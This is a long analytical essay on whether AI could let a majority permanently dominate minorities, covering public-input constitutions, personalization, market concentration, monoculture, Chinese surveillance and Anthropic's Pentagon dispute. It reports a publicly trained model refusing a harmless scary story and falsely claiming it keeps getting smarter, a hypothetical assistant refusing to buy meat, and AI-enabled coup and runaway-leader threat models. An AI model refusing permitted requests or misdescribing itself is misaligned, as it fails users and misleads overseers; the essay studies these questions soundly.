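Even a minority large enough to form its own group gets only a veto. It can block a rule that the AI should argue for closing the minority's schools, but the other group can block a rule that the AI should defend them. If both rules fail, the developer decides what the AI does. Similarly, the groups disagreed about two of the organizers' examples, one placing the common good above individual preferences and the other placing individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers dropped both, so the public's list left the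 question open.

### Equal treatment, but not special treatment

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 resulting principles. Several favour responses that give "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", stay unbiased whatever the topic, and acknowledge more than one correct answer. Others protect particular groups. The AI should be accessible to people with disabilities, encourage acceptance of people of different races, religions and sexual orientations, and avoid racism and sexism. About half of the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution, which had no close match for the principles on disability or on presenting all sides.

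None of the 75 principles on the list requires the AI to give disadvantaged groups priority. The organizers' examples included statements that the AI should put the needs of marginalized communities first and that it should correct historical injustices, but neither is on the list. A statement that AI "should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) was also left out because it had too little overall support.

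Participants mostly agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues measured division on a scale from 0 (everyone on one side) to 1 (an even split), and the median statement scored 0.25. A statement would get that score if 85 percent of participants were in favour, 10 percent were against and 5 percent passed. The researchers suggest that public participation might "transcend partisan divides".

A simpler explanation for much of this agreement is that the statements were vague. Few people would vote against a chatbot that is respectful, friendly or "as smart as possible". Prothro and Grigg's voters were also nearly unanimous about minority rights until they were asked about Communists. CIP's *Community Models*, which describes later work with several smaller communities, reports that people easily agreed on ideas such as "be fair" but found it much harder to say what an AI should do differently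 as a result.

### How the new rules changed the model

Anthropic used a method called Constitutional AI to train two models that differed only in their constitutions. In this method, a grading model compares two responses to each request and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Its choices replace human ratings in part of the training. The model trained on the public's constitution scored about the same as the standard one in mathematics (85.6 against 85.2 percent) and general knowledge (72.3 against 72.4 percent). Human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were.

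The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, which uses ambiguous questions to check whether a model makes assumptions about a group. The improvement was especially large for disability. This is the best evidence that ordinary people's rules helped a vulnerable group, although the test did not measure whether the model was following the disability principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

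Some principles had effects that voters probably did not intend. One favours the "least scary" response, and the public model refused to write a very scary story about death, while the standard model wrote one. Another favours signs of learning and improvement. When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it answered that it was always getting smarter, while the standard model answered that its training had fixed what it knew. Participants had voted without seeing examples of how each principle might change an answer.

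### Asking about particular answers

OpenAI asked more concrete questions in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI had written three of the answers to cover a range of opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

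OpenAI then had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement was therefore weaker on some of the subjects where a majority might want to restrict what others can say or read.

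The rules could also serve a minority badly even though average agreement was 80 percent. If nine people in ten agreed with the model 85 percent of the time and the tenth agreed only 35 percent of the time, the average would still be 80. GPT-5 Thinking had also already learned from human preferences, so it may have agreed with participants partly for that reason and not because the Model Spec matched their views.

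OpenAI looked for proposals with support across the crowd, then reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or as infeasible. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes affected the guidelines on political content. The reviewers also considered dangers that participants had no reason to think about when judging one answer at a time, such as someone using permissive rules to manipulate people on a massive scale. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

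### Adding a minority's objections

Neither company's participants debated one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator that lets people object to a proposed group position before settling on it. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The study covered social and political questions, not rules for AI.

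Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. The system drafts several statements that the group might accept, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a voting method to pick a winner. Members then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it in response. Across experiments with 5,734 participants in total, people generally preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and group members' views often moved closer together.

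The researchers also compared the meaning of the statements with that of the opinions and criticisms behind them. Successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The criticism round matters because it lets dissenters explain what is wrong with the majority's wording, as well as vote against it.

But the method is better at getting a majority to hear objections than at limiting what it can do, because a statement can include an objection while leaving the policy unchanged. Suppose four members of a group want to close a religious community's schools and the fifth belongs to the community. The first draft might simply support closure. After the fifth member criticizes it, the revised version might add that closure would cause real hardship and that the state should help families adjust. The fifth member may well prefer the new version, but the schools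 would still close.

### Proposals that never reached a vote

The moderators of the 2023 exercise removed at least one proposal that would have excluded an unpopular group. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the proposal was that AI "should be restricted from those with a criminal record". The organizers had reasonably decided in advance to leave out ideas that were technically infeasible or concerned the product's features rather than its values. But because the moderators removed this proposal, the exercise cannot show whether most participants would have supported it.

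One community in CIP's later project was made up of people returning to society after long prison terms. They wanted an AI that recognized the psychological effects of imprisonment and told them to speak to a lawyer before contacting a parole officer, because therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what they hear. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed this need. A national vote might not have revealed it either, since few voters have been in prison.

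The screening for familiarity with AI may have excluded other perspectives. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not distort the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had already heard of or used ChatGPT. But the screening required people to have both discussed AI and read about it recently, which is a much stricter test than having heard of a product. The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 742 people in which women, gender minorities and disabled people had more negative attitudes towards AI than others. If people who dislike AI also discuss it less, the screening would have removed more of them. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so nobody knows how many disabled participants supported the principle on disability.

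Both companies also kept the final decision. Anthropic trained a small research model on the public's principles, but the Claude it offered to customers at the time still followed a constitution curated by its employees. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but participants in its exercise could not overrule the company. Company control is a safeguard against a hostile majority only while the company is more tolerant than the public, because a company that disliked a minority could ignore rules the public had written to protect that group.

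### Would a popular vote make models worse?

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* (2026), the blogger Andy Masley argues that people should not want AI models to represent majority opinion at all. He distinguishes two ideas of democracy. In pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs share control of the government, but none can force their way of life on everyone else. Homogenizing democracy is the idea that the good majority already has the right values and society should make everyone else go along with them.

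His example is a town where 80 percent of the people are Catholic and 10 percent are Muslim. If residents vote on every new building, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque, because most voters believe it would promote a false religion. This rule sounds democratic, but it would let the majority decide what the minority may do with land it has bought.

Masley expects that models would become much more conservative and more often wrong if the public voted on their values. He thinks a model that represented the median American would be unsure about evolution. He also cites a poll in which more Americans had a positive view than a negative view of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, though he says some may not have known who Davis was. He is glad that the leading chatbots disagree with the public about Davis.

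In the 2023 exercise, both of Anthropic's models gave survey answers slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, and the public's rules made no measurable difference to this. The result does not support the prediction that public input makes models more conservative. The public model's answers matched those of every political group two to three percentage points less than the other model's did, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. It was also more willing to say that the moon landings were real. Its mistaken claim about its own learning is the better example for Masley, because a rule the public had approved made that answer less accurate.

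But participants had voted on broad principles, and the researchers had discarded the ones that divided them. Masley's argument is about models that adopt popular beliefs directly. If people voted on whether a chatbot should praise Davis or accept evolution, the outcome could be quite different, even if they agreed about "facts" in general. His argument therefore applies better to a vote on individual answers than to a search for rules that opposing groups both accept. Such a search is closer to the pluralist democracy he favours.

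Masley relies heavily on his own judgement of which popular opinions are wrong. This is easier to defend for opinions about evolution than for the conservative moral views he also rejects. He would prefer communities with radically different beliefs to have powerful models of their own. For instance, he sees no injustice in the Taliban having no influence over a private chatbot, because they can avoid it or build another. He would revisit the question if AI came to run all of society, which is close to the permanent-majority scenario. His objection to majority control would then be stronger than ever, but these communities might no longer be able to build their own models.

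### Who may decide for everyone else?

The case for public input is that reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove which moral rules an AI ought to follow, so a company that chooses the rules is imposing values it cannot fully justify. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine whether giving everyone affected a say would solve this problem, and compare that approach with leaving the decision to experts in ethics.

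One argument for public input is that large groups often make better decisions than individuals, an idea that Condorcet's jury theorem puts in mathematical form. If each voter has a 55 percent chance of being right and votes independently, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if each voter has only a 45 percent chance, the majority of 1,001 is almost certain to be wrong. Masley in effect believes that this second case describes the public on some questions. Real voters also influence one another, so their votes aren't independent, and the theorem applies to moral questions only if they have correct answers. Steingrüber and Baum add that the same argument could be made for a large panel of experts.

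They find a different argument more promising: that democratic decisions could prevent illegitimate coercion. In one of their examples, a personal AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of the values its developers gave it. Developers who restrict people in this way need a justification, and the consent of those affected could provide one. To show that this argument favours public input over experts, its supporters would have to show that an AI's rules can really coerce people, that the coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts could not prevent it by other means.

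Steingrüber and Baum doubt that the third claim is easy to establish. A vote needs rules, and people may reject those too. In the 2023 exercise, the outcome depended on the number of groups, the cut-off and the moderators' decisions, none of which the participants chose. A process that requires broad agreement may also produce only a "lowest common normative denominator", too vague to govern what an AI does. The public's principles have this problem, since Huang and colleagues left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflicted. When someone fills these gaps, that person's values again shape the AI.

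They object to the first claim on the grounds that an AI assistant's refusal to buy meat does not coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to a shop, but becomes coercive if everyone has to shop through the same AI. They conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and recommend combining the two, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all follow the same values.

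CIP's experience suggests where people may lack such alternatives. Its three communities finished their constitutions, but members did not use the resulting chatbots much because they could usually get what they needed by giving an ordinary chatbot the right instructions. CIP now thinks collective rules would be more useful for systems that people cannot adjust themselves, such as an AI tutor that a school district gives to thousands of pupils or software that a court uses to manage cases. A religious family in that district could not simply switch tutors, so a vote on the tutor's rules could give the family a say or let the local majority control what the family's children learn.

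## Whether personalization and competing providers protect minorities

A family that cannot replace its school district's AI tutor can still choose among several chatbots at home and adjust each of them. Condition 4 of the permanent-majority scenario is that minorities lack such alternatives, because either one system serves everyone or all the systems lean the same way and nobody can adjust them. This condition does not hold today where people can choose their own chatbots. It could be met later if companies restricted what users can adjust, rival systems gave much the same answers, or a government imposed the same rules on all of them.

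### Fitting a model to one person

The simplest way to personalize a chatbot is to give it written instructions. A member of a religious community could write that her family keeps the community's dietary laws and wants the children to learn its history, and the system would read this before every conversation. With a memory feature, the system gathers such details itself from earlier conversations. Neither method changes the underlying model. Gârbacea (2026) notes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that instructions can guide a model's surface behaviour but do not easily change how it reasons.

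Developers can also train a small add-on for each user and leave the main model unchanged. One graphics processor can serve thousands of these add-ons, so the cost is manageable. Another method gives each user a reward model that combines a shared score with a score based on that user's own choices.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that supports closing the community's schools, but the member would choose that answer only 10 percent of the time. In the earlier calculation, the raters' choices gave the answer a lead of 0.41 points, while her choices put it 2.20 points behind. The developer takes a weighted average of the two scores and trains a neutral model with the same penalty as before (β = 0.1).

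| Weight on her own choices | Answers that support closing the schools |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 0.01% |

The company chooses the weight. At 10 percent, it could truthfully advertise the assistant as personalized, although the assistant would still argue for closing her schools four times out of five. At 50 percent, the assistant would argue in her favour and be more one-sided than the pooled model.

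### How well pooled models serve minorities

Gârbacea argues in a June 2026 paper that developers should stop training models for an average user who may not exist. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful qualifications, pooled preference training produces a direct model that suits the 40 percent badly. A person with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that matches none of them. Personalization would help her without making the model worse for anyone else.

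This is a good argument about style, but the paper contains no experiment, and some of the evidence it cites is weaker than it appears. Gârbacea reports that personalized models did 15 to 30 percent better than ordinary ones on the LaMP benchmark. This result shows that personalization can work, but not that minorities gain most from it. She also credits Santurkar and colleagues with finding that models match liberal, educated, Western populations more closely than other groups, by up to 0.3 points. But their study compared groups within the United States, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was about 0.04 in the model with the clearest shift towards liberals.

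*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence. The study collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers and compared the averages with reward models' scores. The scores followed the human averages less closely when raters disagreed. Training on such scores could therefore favour one answer over another that people like just as much. But the study did not test whether the favoured answer was the majority's, so pooled training may fail minorities through error as well as by favouring the majority.

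### Where personalization stops

Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization." Users could freely adjust tone, length and technical detail. Personalization on political and moral subjects would need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Standards for factual accuracy and for preventing harm to others would be the same for everyone.

Companies have to decide which requests for personalization their assistants will follow. A company might treat a minority community's account of its own history as a belief, which the assistant can adopt, or as misinformation, which the assistant must correct whatever the user wants. If most people considered the account false, correcting it would be easy to defend in public. But if the company set no fixed limits, the community's enemies could use an assistant to help spread lies about it. A minority therefore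 needs limits, but it has little control over where companies set them.

Personalization could also keep the community's case from reaching its opponents. If everyone's assistant adapted to its user, supporters of closure might hear only reasons for closure. Gârbacea recognizes this danger and proposes that systems keep exposing people to other views. She also warns that a system can infer politics, health or sexual orientation from ordinary preferences. The profile an assistant uses to serve a dissenter therefore also reveals that she is one.

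Even an assistant perfectly suited to a dissenter gives her no political power. It can help her teach her children at home, draft a legal challenge or find farmers who might trade votes with her community. This could be a real gain for a group too small to employ lawyers and researchers. But her opponents have assistants too, and if 70 voters in 100 want the schools closed and will not bargain, she still loses by the same margin.

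### The market in late 2026

Estimates of how concentrated the chatbot market is vary widely. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI assistants' websites fell from 71.8 percent in October 2025 to 56.4 percent in September 2026, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). Gemini and Claude gained most of what it lost. But when the marketing agency Graphite used Similarweb's data to count app use as well, ChatGPT's share was 81.4 percent, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the data company Apptopia, which counted only app use, put ChatGPT's share at 45.3 percent early in the year.

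| Assistant | Website visits, September 2026 | Websites and apps, July–September 2026 | Apps, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% | 45.3% |
| Gemini | 25.0% | 5.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4.0% | Not reported |
| Grok | 2.3% | 1.9% | 15.2% |
| Copilot | 1.5% | Not counted | Not reported |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% | Not reported |

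Measured by website visits, the market is as concentrated as one with about 2.6 equal-sized providers. Counting apps too lowers that number to about 1.5. These measures exclude AI built into other products, such as Copilot in Microsoft's office software. Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* adds that a visit may last a few seconds or a whole working session.

For condition 4, a provider's existence matters more than its size, because a dissenter needs only one system that suits her, even if hardly anyone else uses it. People also switch providers. Claude's share of website visits, for example, more than quadrupled in eleven months. But market share affects what everyone else hears about a minority. A community that built its own chatbot could use it to teach its children, while most of the country still learned about the community from ChatGPT.

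Open-weight models make it easier to build such a chatbot. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, retrain it and keep a copy that the developer cannot alter. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

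Other measurements put the lag a little higher or lower. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The newsletter Interconnects AI points out that such tests use simple, standard setups, not the coding tools that companies train their models to use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same coding tasks as the closed models that businesses pay for.

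A lag of a few months hardly matters to a community that wants a tutor or a translator. Hardware may be a bigger obstacle. One of Alibaba's open-weight models consists of 235 billion numbers, which at one byte each take up 235 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Google's Gemma 4 comes in a version with 31 billion, which an expensive home computer can hold. A community could also share the cost of a larger machine, or rent one as long as somebody was willing to provide it.

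### Different companies, similar answers

Having several providers helps a minority less if they all give the same answers. Jiang and colleagues tested how similar different models' answers are, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They covered more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each request. A program then turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 for a perfect match.

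Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

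Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor standard of comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair still had a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

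Part of the effect remained in this test. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all same-request pairs in the original study. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither team knows how often people would choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial to find out, but gave up because they suspected that most participants had used AI to write their answers.

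The same study also found that users can get less predictable answers by asking for them. When the model was told to be a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers that could be classified, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Asking helps someone who already knows she wants an alternative, but someone who has never heard of a minority's view will not think to ask for it.

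In the Washington Post's test, the choice of provider had a large effect on how one-sided the answers were but less effect on their direction, since even Gab's model leaned left. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. If that result holds up, AI made the writers more alike by removing their opinions rather than giving them the majority's.

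### When every employer uses the same system

Similarity between AI systems does more harm when other people use them to judge someone, because that person cannot choose which system they use. This harm can occur without ill will under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that such a group can make worse decisions overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the method each member would have used alone.

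In a simplified example, two firms choose in turn, and both want to hire the one outstanding applicant. If they share an algorithm that identifies her 70 percent of the time, she gets a job 70 percent of the time, because both firms overlook her whenever it fails. If each firm instead uses its own recruiter, who judges independently and identifies her only 50 percent of the time, she gets a job 75 percent of the time, because the second recruiter may notice her after the first has missed her.

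Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm. If its rival uses a recruiter, a firm raises its chance of hiring her from 37.5 to 52.5 percent by switching to the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises that chance from 32.5 to 35 percent. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with a 35 percent chance instead of the 37.5 percent it would have had if both had used recruiters.

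Shared mistakes are especially dangerous for a small group. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30 percent of the qualified graduates of the community's schools. If they judge independently, a graduate who applies to all ten has about a six in a million chance of being rejected everywhere. If they share one algorithm that always makes the same mistakes, her chance is 30 percent. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues call this danger outcome homogenization in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022).

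*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much a hiring market can lose in this way and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. But overall welfare can stay high even when every employer rejects the same few people. If the graduates make up 2 percent of applicants, employers could reject all of them and still fill nearly every job with somebody suitable.

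More AI companies would help only if their systems made different mistakes and employers used different systems. In the example, however, each employer has a reason to buy the most accurate system.

### Giving everyone an AI

Masley's wish for communities to have their own models fits a broader argument that many separately controlled AI systems protect civil liberties better than one democratically controlled system. If a single AI does whatever the voters decide, everyone's freedom depends on the voters' goodwill. But a group that attacks others must expect resistance when millions of people control systems of similar strength.

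Powerful AI would not automatically spread this way, because the first developer to build it could keep it to itself. One proposed solution is to advance in small steps. Each new generation of AI would have to be too weak to defeat all the earlier systems together, and everyone would receive it before anybody built the next. A developer that kept a new generation to itself then could not overpower the slightly older systems everyone else had.

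The plan fails if one provider pulls far ahead, which can happen even if its competitors stay the same number of months behind. A four-month lead is small while capabilities double every year, but if AI speeds up its own development until capabilities double every month, the same lead makes the leader 16 times as capable as its followers. Companies can also hold back their best systems, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so comparisons of released models may understate the leader's advantage.

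Keeping the steps small would probably require an international agreement, inspections of data centres and a way to stop countries or companies that broke the rules. Hanson's objection to world institutions applies here too, since a majority might gain control of an authority strong enough to prevent anyone from pulling ahead. Widespread access also works only if defence is at least as easy as attack. If one hostile person with a powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, frightened citizens might demand central control.

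If everyone has equal access to AI, each group's share is proportional to its size. A 49 percent minority would have almost as much as the majority, which could restore the deterrent that Cederborg's all-powerful AI removes. But a 2 percent minority would face a majority with 49 times as much. A community that small would also need other protection, such as defensive tools that work against a much stronger opponent, or legal rights that the majority respects.

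### One rule for every provider

China has many competing AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Since August 2023, all of them have had to follow the same content rules when they offer generative AI to the Chinese public. These rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, forbid content that incites separatism. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment, and regulators can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

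A Tibetan who wanted help arguing for independence could try DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, but China's measures on generative AI would require all three companies to refuse. Personal settings would not help her, because providers must comply whatever the user prefers. The measures also require companies to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity and belief. Rules that bind every provider can therefore protect a minority from discrimination while denying it help in making its political case.

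An elected legislature could pass the same kind of law as China, even though China's government does not answer to a majority in free elections. Competition protects a minority from a biased company because a rival may offer something better, but it gives little protection against a law that also applies to the rival. A majority with enough votes to close the minority's schools may also have enough to ban chatbots from defending those schools, unless a constitution protects the chatbots' speech or the users' right to receive it.

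Companies can resist governments, and customers may reward them for it. According to Infobae, Claude rose to first place in Apple's American app store in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. But having many providers gives alternatives to governments as well as dissenters, and a government that wants to use AI against dissenters needs only one willing supplier. If seven companies each had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, there would still be a 79 percent chance that at least one agreed.

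Open-weight models are harder to control, because a government cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. China's measures apply to services for the public in China, so someone abroad can run a Chinese model and retrain it to discuss Tibet. People in a country that banned such models could keep using them secretly on their own machines. But if they could no longer obtain new models, their copies would fall further behind each year, and anything the community published using them could still attract police attention.

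## The difference between a biased default and enforced silence

The permanent-majority scenario combines two threats, AI that favors the majority by default and enforced suppression, and evidence about one is often of little use in judging the other. Someone who keeps a banned chatbot on her own computer no longer has to rely on the approved ones, but it can't protect her if cameras recognize her on the way to a forbidden religious school and the police arrive the next morning.

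| | Majority-tilted default | Enforced suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Mostly the companies that train and configure AI systems | A government, or whoever controls its police |
| Whether people can leave | Yes, wherever they can choose or adjust their own AI | Only by leaving the country |
| Capability needed | An ordinary chatbot | A reliable way to identify dissenters and a way to punish them |
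| How visible the harm is | One user may never notice, but outsiders can test for it | The people punished know, but fear hides how many others keep quiet |
| How people reverse it | The company retrains the model, or users switch | Voters, courts or officials have to stop the authorities |
| Which replies apply | Hedged answers, better training methods, personalization, competition | Legal rights, divided control of the police, people and companies that refuse to help |

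Strict limits on police powers do not make a chatbot's answers more balanced. Some cases fall between a biased default and enforced silence. For example, a school's AI tutor may be biased and pupils may be unable to replace it, but nobody punishes them for disagreeing with it.

Most of the evidence about AI and majority opinion concerns defaults rather than enforcement. Enforcement is the subject of Condition 5, that AI makes suppression easy by replacing the people whose cooperation would otherwise be needed.

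### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether Chinese police bought facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduced unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (such as threats to boycott) between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

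The data cover 344 prefectures, the level of government below the province. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Measuring whether the technology worked is harder. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got round this problem by using the weather, which police cannot control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a local protest takes place. The researchers first identified the weather conditions associated with more unrest, then checked whether those conditions had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police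 had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

The effect was smaller. In their simplest estimate, with both weather and unrest measured in standard deviations, the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest was

0.92 − 0.23 × S,

where S is how far a prefecture's earlier purchases were above the average, also in standard deviations. If such weather would add 100 incidents in a prefecture with average purchases, it would add about 75 in one that was a standard deviation above average. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone did not have this effect.

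The researchers also tested other explanations. Governments that buy a lot of AI might be better run, but AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. Neither past unrest nor the number of police officers hired explained the result.

But the police chose where the technology went, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could still explain the result. The simplest estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, although the versions that control for population are significant at the usual 5 percent level. The method also relies on protests that the weather could encourage or prevent, so its results may not apply to people determined enough to protest in any conditions.

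The main analysis also excludes contracts signed by provincial and central governments. In Xinjiang, home to the mostly Muslim Uyghur minority, the provincial government issued almost 40 percent of the police AI contracts. The study is therefore weaker evidence about surveillance of an ethnic minority than about control of local protest in general. Beraja and colleagues add that they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

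The study found that suppression also helped the companies that supplied the tools for it. Two years after winning a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Many of these were for commercial customers. These companies were also more likely to start exporting. Governments that want such tools, elected or not, may therefore find them increasingly easy to buy.

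China's government does not have to win competitive elections, so none of this shows a majority using AI against a minority. Many of the protesters may have held opinions most of their neighbours shared. The study is better evidence that AI can help a government control its population, whether or not the majority supports that government.

### The people who could refuse

Clerks, police officers and soldiers who were told to suppress a group could refuse, work slowly or warn the victims. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group trying to seize power could use AI to do these people's work.

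If an order to close the religious community's schools needs 200 officials, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing or leaking it, the chance that all of them cooperate is 13 percent. If AI reduces the number of officials needed to five, the chance rises to 95 percent.

Real officials are not independent. They copy one another, fear punishment and often agree with the order, especially when a majority of the public does too. One refusal rarely stops a policy. Majorities have persecuted minorities with entirely human staff, so condition 5 matters most for policies that officials would find shocking or that would take too many of them to carry out. A few inspectors can enforce a ban on a school, but finding every family that teaches the community's religion at home, year after year, would once have needed an enormous number of informers.

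The Chinese evidence supports a modest version of the argument. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer people a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology replaced some of the officers who would have met protesters face to face, but departments still needed people to interpret and act on its results. The data end in 2020, before AI systems could do much office work.

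AI could also make refusal more effective. Two hundred officials will disagree about which orders to refuse, and a government can replace the ones who object. Copies of the same AI model will probably all respond to an order in much the same way, so if the developer has trained the model to refuse, the government may lose its whole workforce at once. But if the developer has trained it to obey, nobody is left to object. The check on the government would then depend on a few decisions about training, and on who gets to make them, instead of on many people's consciences.

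### A company that refused

The US Defense Department and Anthropic have been fighting over such a decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which also draws on CNBC and Reuters, summarizes a court petition in which Anthropic describes how the dispute began. By Anthropic's account, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, then insisted in September that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

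In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On March 4, Hegseth sent the company two notices under two different laws, each designating it a supply chain risk. Military contractors could no longer use its products in their work for the Defense Department. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results.

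In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of them, ruling that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticism. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

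The two judges who sided with the department relied on Anthropic's practice of building its restrictions into the model. They thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would fail to do something the military considered authorized and necessary. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

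On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision, if necessary with all its judges. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By November 20, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

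For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. But the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government or order it to remove the two restrictions.

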